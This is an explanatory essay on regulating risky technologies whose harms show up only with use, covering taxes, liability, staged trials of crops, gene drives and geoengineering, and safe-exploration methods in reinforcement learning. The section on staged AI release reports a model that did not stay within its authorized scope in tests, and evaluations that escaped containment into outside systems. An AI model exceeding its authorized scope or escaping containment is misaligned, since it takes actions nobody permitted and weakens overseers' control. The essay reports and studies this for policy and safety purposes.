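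A tax on each sector can correct both when sectors adopt a new technology and in what order. Acemoglu and Lensman set the tax equal to the expected harm that the firm ignores. In the slower-growing example, a sector with a social damage of 4 and a private damage of 2 would initially pay 71 percent of the output it could get from the new technology. After 40 years without a disaster, the tax would fall to 12 percent. In the faster-growing example, it would start at five times output, which amounts to a ban. A single tax for all sectors is easier to administer but cannot change the order in which they adopt. If the most dangerous sectors are those whose firms bear the least harm, the best single tax makes every sector switch at the same time.

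*Sector limits.* Acemoglu and Lensman also propose letting low-damage sectors use the technology freely and barring the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often means a supervised trial. They prove that if firms ignore part of the harm, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation, and that adding a tax is better still. They compare it to the European Union's AI rules, which place heavier duties on high-risk uses.

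In the model, a sector barred from using a technology still learns about its dangers, because they become apparent over time. If they become apparent only through use, temporarily barring some sectors works only if use in the others can reveal what would go wrong in the barred ones. Mistakes in an AI system that recommends films may reveal little about how a similar system would fail in a hospital. A temporary ban on hospital use would then expire while the risks in hospitals were still unknown.

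Liability gives a firm a reason to think about unknown harms from the start, because the firm must pay for any that later come to light. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans studies two competing designs of a technology whose harms become known only through use. He finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many cases, and better than taxes where the harm is uncertain.

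He also finds a reason to put more research into a leading design that may be harmful. Suppose a design may do harm of 1.5, and each advance adds 1 to its benefit. After one advance, people should abandon the design if the harm turns out to be real, but after two it is worth keeping anyway. More research can therefore keep a design worth using even if it proves harmful. This holds only if the harm does not grow with the design's abilities, and Acemoglu and Lensman fear that for AI it does.

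Liability may discourage innovation. Gans cites Galasso and Luo (2022), who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Liability also fails if a firm cannot pay for the full damage. In the two-period example, if the probability of harm is 20 percent and a firm is liable for the full damage of 4, it would release to 69 percent of the economy, as the planner would. If its assets covered only 1.2 of the 4, it would release to everyone.

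Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue instead that markets usually reward innovation too little, and that overly strict AI rules make this worse and reduce experimentation. A firm that ignores some of the harm may also capture only some of the benefit, so the models above overstate the need for restraint where benefits spill over to others.

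### A speed limit that changes with the news

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) observe that earlier studies of technology regulation considered learning by waiting or learning by doing, but not both. In their model, a firm raises the scale of a technology step by step and can never reduce it. Both larger scale and more time bring information, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect may appear only after enough people have used a product for long enough. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator does not know how much more the firm knows or how much of the harm the firm takes into account.

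They show that the regulator can guard against the worst case with an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date it limits the firm to the largest scale it would choose itself given the evidence so far, and it raises the limit only when new evidence justifies it. The firm may go slower, and society does not lose on average if it does, because a firm that wants to expand more than society would like must have a good reason to wait for news if it holds back.

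The two-period example shows how a tax can fail when the regulator misjudges how much of the damage the firm bears. Suppose the probability of harm is 20 percent, nobody can withdraw the technology, and the planner's best choice is to release it to 69 percent of people. A firm that bears 2 of the total damage of 4 would release to everyone without a tax, but a first-period tax of about 0.53 per unit would make it stop at 69 percent. If the firm actually bore only 1.2, it would pay the same tax and still release to everyone. A limit of 69 percent works in both cases.

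Under that protection, even a firm that privately knew the technology was safe would have to stop at 69 percent, whereas under the tax it would expand further. The result therefore suits a regulator that cares more about the worst case than the average one. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume a single firm that loses something if the technology proves harmful, so the result does not cover a firm that would profit even then.

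They prove that, if scale can take only a finite number of values, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A regulator who promised a permanent ban, for instance, would want to lift it after good news. To set the speed limit, the regulator still has to estimate how much it will learn from scale and how much from time. Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about this.

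### Asking the people who built it

Asking firms, which often know more about a new technology than anyone else, may do little to solve this problem. In the model in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), a regulator decides whether to approve an innovation. Firms know how good their products will be, and the best product takes the whole market. New firms earn nothing without approval, so they recommend it whenever they would win the market, whatever the effect on society, and the regulator learns nothing useful from them.

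The existing market leader's advice is more informative, because a bad innovation could reduce its current profits. But it recommends approval only if it would also win the new market. If all firms are equally likely to win and the regulator can only say yes or no, the leader recommends approval at most half the time with two firms and at most a tenth of the time with ten. As more firms compete, a regulator who mainly wants to avoid harm becomes less likely to approve anything, even though the best product available improves.

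Callander and Li use the example of FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the leading radio company, told the American regulator that FM would interfere with existing broadcasts and with television. Nobody could test these claims at the time, and the resulting restrictions delayed FM for more than a decade. The case shows how a regulator can block a good technology by relying on an interested party, although it is only one episode and their model allows for other outcomes. Callander and Li suggest temporarily delaying competition or allowing takeovers, so that the leading firm has less to fear from a good innovation.

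Firms face a similar question when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The model favours full deployment when the firm can learn only from full production, and adoption in stages when it can learn from pilots. What a firm learns in production may be useless if it applies only to a system that the firm soon replaces. An argument for rapid release therefore has to show both that use is informative and that the lessons will still apply to the next version.

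AI models change quickly, so several years without a disaster under one version may be weak evidence that the next is safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the probability of a disaster falls with every year that passes without one, although the technology keeps becoming more capable. If greater capability can create new dangers, the planner should sometimes become less confident that the technology is safe as it improves, and should be able to tighten limits on its use as well as loosen them.

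## Can a small trial show what a full release would do?

The usual compromise between releasing a new technology and holding it back is to try it on a small scale first. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends this for AI, because small experiments can reveal harms while the damage can still be limited. The compromise works only if the trial is informative about full-scale use and stays contained, and the people running it can stop it.

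### What each condition is worth

Suppose releasing a technology would gain 10 if it is safe and lose 50 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20 percent. Full release would lose 2 on average, so a planner with no more information should hold the technology back. A trial subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. If the trial always exposes a harm, the planner releases the technology only when it is safe, and the plan gains an average of (0.8 × 10) − 0.5 = 7.5. The table shows what happens when the trial has a defect.

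| Trial | Average value of the plan |
|---|---|
| Exposes any harm, stays contained, costs nothing to stop | 7.5 |
| Exposes a harm only half the time | 2.5 |
| Escapes half the time | 2.5 |
| Costs 20 to stop after bad news | 3.5 |
| Exposes a harm only half the time and escapes half the time | 0 |

A trial escapes if it turns into a full release before anyone can act on the result. A trial that is certain to escape is worth −2.5, the value of an untested release minus the cost of the trial. Missing a harm and letting one escape both leave a harmful technology in full use. In this example, a trial with either defect is still worth running, but a trial with both is worthless.

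Small trials are most likely to miss rare harms. If no harm occurs in *n* independent uses, we can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of harm per use is below about 3/*n*. So even if a trial with 3,000 users finds no harm, the chance could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 people harmed among 10 million users. A larger trial would narrow that range, but it might still miss harms that take years to build up or that appear only when use is widespread.

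### Genetically modified crops

Crop trials come closest to meeting all three conditions. The modification in a farm crop is not supposed to spread, as *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* points out, and researchers can usually destroy a plot at the end of the season.

Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, in the early 2000s, were among the largest trials of this kind. Researchers studied beet, maize and oilseed rape genetically modified to tolerate weedkillers. They sowed half of each of roughly 60 fields per crop with the modified variety and half with a conventional one, then counted the weeds and insects. The modified beet and rape left fewer weeds and weed seeds, which feed farmland birds, while the modified maize left more. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers used with each crop, so a laboratory study of the plants alone would not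 have found them.

Trials like these could not show what happens when farmers spray the same weedkiller on the same land for many years. American farmers began planting soybeans that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate in 1996, and weeds that survive glyphosate later became a widespread problem. Suppose one weed in 100 million is naturally resistant. A trial on a million weeds has a 1 percent chance of including a resistant one, but farmers who spray 10 billion will leave about 100 survivors to breed.

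Some trials also let modified genes spread beyond their fields. In 2004, scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that pollen from Oregon plantings of creeping bentgrass, a turf grass modified to tolerate glyphosate, had fertilized other grass up to 21 kilometres away. Bentgrass is pollinated by wind and has many wild relatives nearby, so a distance that would contain another crop was too short.

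### Gene drives in mosquitoes

A mosquito normally passes any one copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A *gene drive* is an engineered change that passes to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it gives the insects no advantage. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, either by reducing the number of mosquitoes or by making them unable to carry the parasite.

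If a gene drive passes to every offspring, does its carriers no harm and starts in 1 percent of the gene copies in a population that mates at random, the share of copies without the drive is squared in each generation. After nine generations, the drive is in more than 99 percent of copies. A release a hundred times smaller would reach the same level after 16 generations, so a smaller trial only delays the outcome by seven generations. Real drives spread less well, because they may weaken their carriers, mosquitoes may evolve resistance, and rivers or deserts may separate populations.

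*The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* describes the four phases in the World Health Organization's guidance for testing modified mosquitoes. Researchers begin in the laboratory, move to field sites with physical or ecological barriers, then run open field trials, and finally monitor the mosquitoes after a health programme has deployed them. Each step requires a risk assessment and new authorization.

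A self-sustaining drive does not fit this scheme well. According to *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, separate phases may not be possible once such a drive leaves the laboratory, and researchers may do better to treat field testing as a continuum of expanding releases. Laboratory safety testing then matters more, because a regulator may have no later chance to stop the releases and return to the starting conditions.

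Whether a field release is reversible depends on the type of drive. *Pathway to Deployment* warns that a *low-threshold* drive, which can spread from a very small release, would be hard to remove if it proved harmful, because it spreads quickly and persists. Geneticists have proposed drives that spread only after they reach a large share of the population, so that releasing ordinary mosquitoes could remove them. They have also proposed using a second drive to overwrite the first, but that would add another modification to the wild population instead of restoring the original. A regulator should treat an open release of a low-threshold drive as irreversible, even if the researchers call it a trial.

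Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Target Malaria, a research project, hopes to run field trials in an African country by 2030. Burkina Faso suspended the project's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. In Tanzania, a team at the Ifakara Health Institute presented its own gene-drive technology in June 2026, as The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026) reports. Waiting also carries risk, since malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024.

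Releases without a gene drive are much easier to test. In Singapore, researchers chose 15 clusters of high-rise housing and randomly assigned eight of them to receive male mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that prevents the eggs of their wild mates from hatching. ScienceBlog's *Singapore fought dengue by releasing more mosquitoes* reports that after about two years of releases, traps in those eight clusters caught a seventh as many adult females as traps elsewhere, and dengue was about a third as common. The estimate is uncertain because there were only 15 clusters and residents knew which ones had the mosquitoes. The males leave no surviving offspring with wild females, so wild mosquitoes can recover once the releases stop. The trial is therefore contained and reversible, and it helps show whether fewer mosquitoes mean less disease, but it doesn't show how a gene drive would spread.

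### Particles in the stratosphere

*Solar geoengineering* would cool the planet by putting reflective particles, usually sulphates, into the stratosphere. A gene drive might start on an isolated island, but nobody can isolate one part of the atmosphere. In The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, Martin Bunzl, a philosopher at Rutgers University, contrasts geoengineering with a vaccine, which researchers can try on one person without putting everyone else at risk.

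Bunzl and several climate scientists argued in 2010 that only full-scale use could test the method of cooling the planet by putting sulphur in the stratosphere. First, sulphur added to air that already contains a particle cloud makes the existing particles grow, and larger particles cool less, so an experiment in clean air cannot show how well a lasting cloud would work. Second, ordinary variation in the climate can hide the effect of a small trial. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C the next year. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 put in about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not distinguish any effect on the climate from ordinary variation.

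MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied with a climate model in which they dimmed and brightened the sun in regular cycles. Switching the cooling on and off helps because a small steady effect would be hard to separate from other gradual changes. If the test has a strength of *u* watts per square metre and lasts *N* years, the error in the estimated response, as a share of that response, is

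1/(*s* × *u* × √*N*),

where *s* measures how clearly the response stands out from natural variation. The table gives the length of test needed at a strength of 1 watt per square metre, calculated from their formula. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take about 3.7 watts.

| What the test measures | *s* | Years for an error of 50% | Years for an error of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
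| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

Halving the strength of a test quadruples the time it needs to reach the same precision. A weaker test can still rule out extreme responses. MacMynowski and colleagues calculate that a ten-year test at 0.4 watts per square metre would show, with 90 percent confidence, that the temperature change from 3.7 watts is at most 1.5°C larger than estimated. But by their formula the error would be about 95 percent of the response, so the test could not reliably distinguish the cooling from no effect.

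A short test also gives a different result from lasting dimming. In their model, global temperature responds about 3.5 times as strongly to lasting dimming as to a four-year cycle, so researchers would have to scale up the result, and they would miss any process slower than the test. Rainfall over land, however, responds about as strongly to short cycles as to slow ones. With a two-year cycle, the change in Indian rainfall per degree of global cooling can be seven times as large as under lasting use. A short test, or a volcanic eruption, would therefore greatly exaggerate the loss of rain relative to the cooling.

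The reply is convincing for global temperature, where a partial test could provide useful information within a decade or two. The 2010 argument holds up better for regional rainfall, on which billions of people depend for food, because the test would have to last for generations. MacMynowski and colleagues also left out the growth of particles, and they accept that a test large enough to affect the climate would amount to a partial deployment. At 1 watt per square metre, detecting a local change in temperature would take more than 50 years over most of the planet. If a country blamed a drought on the test, it would rarely be possible to prove whether the test was the cause.

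Stopping would be easier after a small test than after a large one. Climate models show that if people suddenly stopped a full-scale programme to cool the climate, the planet would warm much faster than if they had never started. A weaker test would offset less warming, so less would return. Stopping also requires someone with the authority to do it. ARIA, a British government funding agency with a £56.8 million research programme on cooling the climate, reports in *Who decides?* (2026) that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use such technology or who would control it.

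Companies may also acquire an interest in continuing. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), the start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments.

### What became of the outdoor experiments

Most planned experiments are too small to test the climate's response. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, they range from one kilogram to one tonne of material, and intermediate ones could use up to 1,000 tonnes. Even that is less than a thousandth of what the 2008 eruption released. Such experiments can show how particles form, but people have still resisted them.

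Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to study particles from a balloon. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a test flight that would have released nothing, after objections from groups including the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard later cancelled the project (Mathur, 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*). A start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits". It had reported releasing only about 0.1 tonnes in total, far too little to have a measurable effect on the climate. Objections thus stopped a university experiment designed to produce knowledge, while a company went ahead with releases that taught almost nothing.

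ARIA is funding five small outdoor experiments, although the British government has no plans to deploy the technology. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out a longer sequence for the research organization Reflective, based on clinical trials. After modelling and laboratory work, researchers would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide to watch particles form. They would then make a larger, sustained release to track how winds carry the particles, and only after that consider a slow start to actual cooling. Between phases, independent reviewers would judge the evidence against criteria set in advance.

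Gruener estimates that this research would take at least ten years and $370 million to support a well-informed decision on whether to begin cooling. Current models disagree by a factor of about two on how much a given amount of sulphur would cool the planet. She expects the 10-tonne phase to reduce that uncertainty by about a quarter, and the larger release to bring the total reduction to about two thirds. These forecasts come from an organization that promotes the research. Even if they are right, about a third of the uncertainty would remain when the decision was due.

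### Staged release of artificial intelligence

Developers of the most capable AI models also release them in stages. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026, and said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying users would get access over the following days. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra*, the company had identified it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

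Restricting the riskiest functions helps contain harm, but a few days between stages leave little time to learn from the first users. Vetted organizations are also less likely than the general public to misuse a model, so a first stage without misuse is weak evidence that misuse will be rare later. Other harms may not appear in a small group. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which covers the work by Gans discussed earlier, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real market deployment.

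A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that define it, have been published for anyone to download. A developer can also stop before release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The tests worked as a trial should, because a bad result changed the decision while the company could still reverse course.

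Tests before release need containment too. In 2026, some evaluations that developers had meant to contain reached outside organizations' systems. OpenAI described one case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed others. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. A containment failure can therefore also interrupt the testing that would reveal other dangers.

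### Simulation, laboratory work and natural experiments

Substitutes for a trial usually miss more harms but rarely let the technology escape. In this section's opening example, a laboratory study that exposes a harm half the time is worth 2.5, the same as a perfectly informative trial that escapes half the time. In general, if the two cost the same, the study is better whenever its chance of missing a harm is lower than the trial's chance of escaping. Doing the study first and running the trial only if the study finds nothing is worth about 4.6, nearly twice the value of either alone, because the study removes half of the harmful technologies before any of them can escape.

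Laboratory results can exaggerate harm as well as miss it. In 1999, researchers reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars often died after eating leaves dusted with pollen from maize modified to produce an insecticide. Field studies published two years later found that caterpillars seldom encountered enough of the pollen to suffer much harm. The laboratory experiment had tested how toxic the pollen was but not how much of it a caterpillar would eat in the wild.

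Simulation adds no physical risk, but its results depend on what the modellers already know. Today's climate models disagree about how much cooling a tonne of sulphur would cause, and more runs would not show which is right. Gruener attributes about 40 percent of the disagreement to how particles form and grow. A small release can measure this process, which no amount of computing can do, though it is far too small to test the climate's response.

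Natural experiments have already happened at full scale, so they add no new risk. An eruption such as Pinatubo's is too brief to imitate a permanent particle layer, but MacMynowski and colleagues note that a model that correctly reproduces an eruption's effects deserves more confidence when it predicts those of a lasting layer. The P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself within the genome, is a natural counterpart to gene drives. It spread through wild populations of a common fruit fly worldwide within a few decades of the twentieth century. Its spread shows that such elements can cross continents without help, but it provides no evidence about what would happen to malaria or to the animals that eat mosquitoes.

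## How can a learning algorithm explore when some mistakes are permanent?

People who plan a trial can decide in advance which losses to accept, but a program that learns by trial and error has to make that decision at every step. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. It learns by acting, because it can find out an action's reward only by taking that action.

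Theorists judge such a program by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best *policy*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per step falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. Many algorithms have this guarantee, generally because they try every action often enough to find the best one. The proofs therefore assume that the program can recover from any mistake, either because someone periodically resets it to its starting point or because the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the program can get from any situation to any other.

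### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a program chooses between two actions over 1,000 steps. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each time. In a good world, the risky action gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. In a bad world, it gives no reward for the remaining steps, and the program can never go back to the safe action.

If the program could go back, it would try the risky action once and return to the safe one if the trial gave no reward. In the bad world it would lose 0.5 in total, however many steps followed, so its average regret would fall toward zero.

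If the risky action can't be undone, a program that never tries it loses 500 in the good world, and one that tries it immediately loses 500 in the bad world. Delaying or randomizing the trial doesn't solve the problem. Until the program tries the risky action, it sees the same payments in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If on average a fraction *x* of the steps come after the trial begins, its regret is 500(1 − *x*) in the good world and 500*x* in the bad one. These add up to 500, so every algorithm loses at least 250 on average in one of the worlds. Tossing a fair coin at the start achieves this minimum, with an average loss of 250 in each world. The minimum grows in proportion to the number of steps, so no algorithm can be no-regret in both worlds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible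 Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

A Bayesian program tries the risky action only if it believes the good world is more likely than not. The trial reveals at once which world the program is in, but the program cannot go back if the world is bad, so the testing value is zero, as in the earlier threshold example. If it could go back, it should try the risky action even if the chance of a good world were only about one in 1,000.

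The Bayesian program does as well as possible on average if its belief is right, but it has no guarantee that holds whichever world is real.

### A weaker standard that still leads to ruin

Some theorists use a weaker standard that compares the program only with the best policy from its current position. A program trapped in the bad world then has no further regret, because every action earns no reward. An *asymptotically optimal* program meets a standard of this type. In any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached.

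Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this standard is dangerous. If the real environment offers no way to secure almost the highest possible reward for ever, an asymptotically optimal program will either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself.

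The argument starts with a program that has stopped trying an action. In some possible environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, one more try would bring the highest reward forever. The program has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop trying the action. If each try carries a 1 percent chance of destruction, the program has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

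A Bayesian program can avoid this outcome by ceasing to explore. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 afterwards, with an even chance that the reward never starts. The program values the reward at each step at 0.9 of the same reward one step earlier. It should try the second action at the start, because there is a one-quarter chance that the action already gives a reward. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward drops to about 1 percent, and the program should not try it again. It may then miss the reward permanently, like the fishery manager who gives up on a lighter harvest after a few unlucky years. Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable, given what happens to programs that never stop exploring.

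### Staying where return is possible

A program can also explore only places from which it can probably return. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define a policy as safe at level *δ* if the program could get home with probability at least *δ* when someone recalls it at an unknown time. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and action.

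The definition requires a single plan for returning that works well enough across all the worlds the program considers possible. Suppose a robot knows that one of the two doors in the next room leads home and the other leads to a pit, but not which is which. A route home certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50 percent chance of taking it.

Averaging over possible worlds can also hide a trap. Suppose a door either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. A robot that keeps pushing has a 50 percent chance of getting out. But in the average of the two worlds, each push succeeds half the time, so the robot seems certain to get out eventually.

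Checking whether a safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. As a result, their program sometimes rejects safe moves.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, in 15,000 steps.

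| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that judged safety by the average of the possible worlds did as badly, even at the 98 percent level. Among the rovers with a sound requirement, those with a looser one learned more, but the user must decide whether the extra knowledge is worth the greater risk of losing the rover. The results come from one simulated area, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show where it lies in other areas.

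The rover could explore safely because it started with a satellite map and could measure heights from a distance, which let it learn about a slope before driving down it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, for environments in which each action has a predictable result. Its program starts from a set of situations known to be safe and expands outwards. This works if measurements at the edge of the safe set reveal what lies just beyond it. In the threshold example they revealed nothing, so the program could not safely expand at all.

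Requiring a program to stay where return is possible doesn't remove regret in the two-world example. If the bad world has a probability of 10 percent, a program with a 98 percent safety level never tries the risky action. In the good world, it then forgoes 0.5 in reward per step forever. It would still never try the risky action if the reward were 1,000.

### Asking someone who knows

A program that can ask a *mentor*, a person or another program that already acts well, can learn without taking the risk itself. In the two-world example, the program can avoid all regret by asking one question of a mentor who knows which world is real.

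Cohen and colleagues designed a Bayesian program called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions and their results, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, the chance that it defers falls to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

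Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, some with rewards and about a fifth with traps that the program could never leave. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal programs, and deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The comparison favours Mentee because only its mentor knew where the traps were, but the method is meant for situations where a mentor has such knowledge.

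Mentee explores safely, but it could still enter a trap when it acts on its own estimate of what is best. Its guarantee would hold even then, because the mentor could do no better from inside the trap.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models each action as having some chance of avoiding an irreparable error, and the program tries to maximize the product of these chances. The program's total extra risk, compared with that of the mentor it can ask for help, must fall to zero as the planned number of steps grows. It is not enough for the average risk per step to fall to zero. A program that runs for 10,000 steps with a 1 percent risk at each is almost certain to fail, and one that runs for a million steps with a 0.1 percent risk at each is even more likely to fail.

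A mentor alone isn't enough to make exploration safe. In the worst case, a program that asks ever more rarely is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose situations fall into 1,000 groups, and the right action in one group says nothing about the right action in another. A program that runs for a million steps and asks 100 questions learns the right action in at most 100 groups. In the rest it has to guess, and about half its guesses are wrong. That makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so even if each carries an average risk of only 0.025 percent, the program has practically no chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

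Two assumptions make success possible. First, the mentor's policy must be simple enough for a program to learn from examples in the ordinary way. Second, what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. If a mentor has chosen a treatment for a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, for example, the same treatment is probably right for a 3.1-millimetre spot.

The program then predicts what the mentor would do and follows the prediction if the mentor has approved that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning limits the number of wrong predictions, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each one can do. If the program makes 20 wrong predictions and each adds at most 0.1 percent to the risk, the total extra risk is at most 2 percent.

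### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

A program can easily avoid catastrophe if it does nothing useful. In the two-world example, the safe action is certain to avoid it. The 2025 paper shows that a program can also earn high rewards in an environment with irreversible actions while asking for help less and less often, which the 2024 paper had left open.

The paper compares the program and the mentor from the same starting point, so a program that enters the bad world while its mentor enters the good one loses almost the full reward at every later step. The proof shows that, because the program never sees rewards and only imitates the mentor, its total extra risk is small under every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions. These include definitions that count missing the situations the mentor would have reached. A program that rarely misses those situations earns nearly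 what the mentor would.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The table shows the resulting number of questions, leaving out constant factors.

| Measurements per situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 10% |
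|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The result proves that such learning is possible, but it is far from practical for a robot with dozens of sensors. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that starting the program with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. The algorithm also has to judge exactly how similar two situations are. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem, and a program that mistakes a strange situation for a familiar one will not ask for help.

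The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. If the mentor in the two-world example has always used the safe action, the program will do the same. In the good world it will have no regret compared with the mentor but will earn only half of what it could. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) showed that a program can eventually outdo its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires the numbers of situations and possible environments to be finite. In the two-world example, it helps only if the mentor sometimes takes the risky action, which a mentor who takes only safe actions would do only in the good world.

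Asking a mentor therefore works best where people have already learned from past harm, as surgeons and pilots have. Where nobody has, the mentor can't tell which of the two worlds they are in any better than the program can. Plaut and colleagues suggest studying programs that learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person does after food poisoning, though their present model does not cover this. Such learning would help only where survivable mistakes resemble fatal ones, much as small steps help only where a warning sign precedes a collapse.

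### Learning from records which actions are permanent

A program may not know which actions are irreversible. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that judging this takes a working knowledge of physics, which such programs usually lack. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) proposed estimating reversibility from recorded experience. They train a program to put pairs of events in chronological order. The program can learn that a vase was whole before it was broken, but it cannot tell whether a door was open before it was closed, because doors change both ways. Pairs that always occur in the same order probably have an irreversible action between them.

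The method needs no human labels, but it needs records of irreversible events. If a reversible change is equally likely to appear in either order, three recordings will all show the same order a quarter of the time, while ten will do so only 0.2 percent of the time. A program that learns about each object separately would therefore have to see several vases break to be confident that the damage is permanent, though one that generalizes from similar objects would need fewer. A simulator can supply these records without breaking real objects, if things break in it the way they do in the world.

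Records can also make a reversible action look permanent. If people often put jars on a high shelf but nobody takes one down while the program is recording, shelving a jar looks as permanent as breaking it. This error only makes the program too cautious. It is worse if the records leave out an irreversible action. In the two-world example, nobody has yet tried the risky action, so there are no records of it to put in order. Plaut and colleagues (2024) point out that the method has no formal regret guarantee.

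*Learning to Undo* (2025) tries to fix practical weaknesses in the 2021 method. It argues that the earlier method judges reversibility within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. The earlier method also applies one cut-off to every situation, although the right degree of caution may vary. *Learning to Undo* replaces the ordering task with a running estimate of how often the program gets back within a chosen number of steps, and adds a mechanism that returns the program to an earlier state. That mechanism suits a simulator or a computer system with backups, but it cannot undo the crash of a real vehicle.

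In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a program learns to recognize irreversible states and asks for help when it detects that it is in one. This could save a person from watching a robot constantly in case it pushes an object out of reach. But the program asks only after the robot has entered such a state, which is too late if the robot has crashed.

*Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) studies how a program can learn when and how to intervene during training, depending on whether it can still recover. It proves that fixed rules for intervening can keep losing a constant amount per step. For example, a rule that intervenes whenever the program is uncertain fails if the program is confident in a state from which it needs rescuing. Programs that ask a mentor only in unfamiliar situations may have the same weakness. The learned rule does better on average if the best way to intervene changes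 slowly. But the paper compares it with the best available rule for intervening, not with the best policy, and caps the loss at each step at 1, so a low average loss could still include an early disaster.

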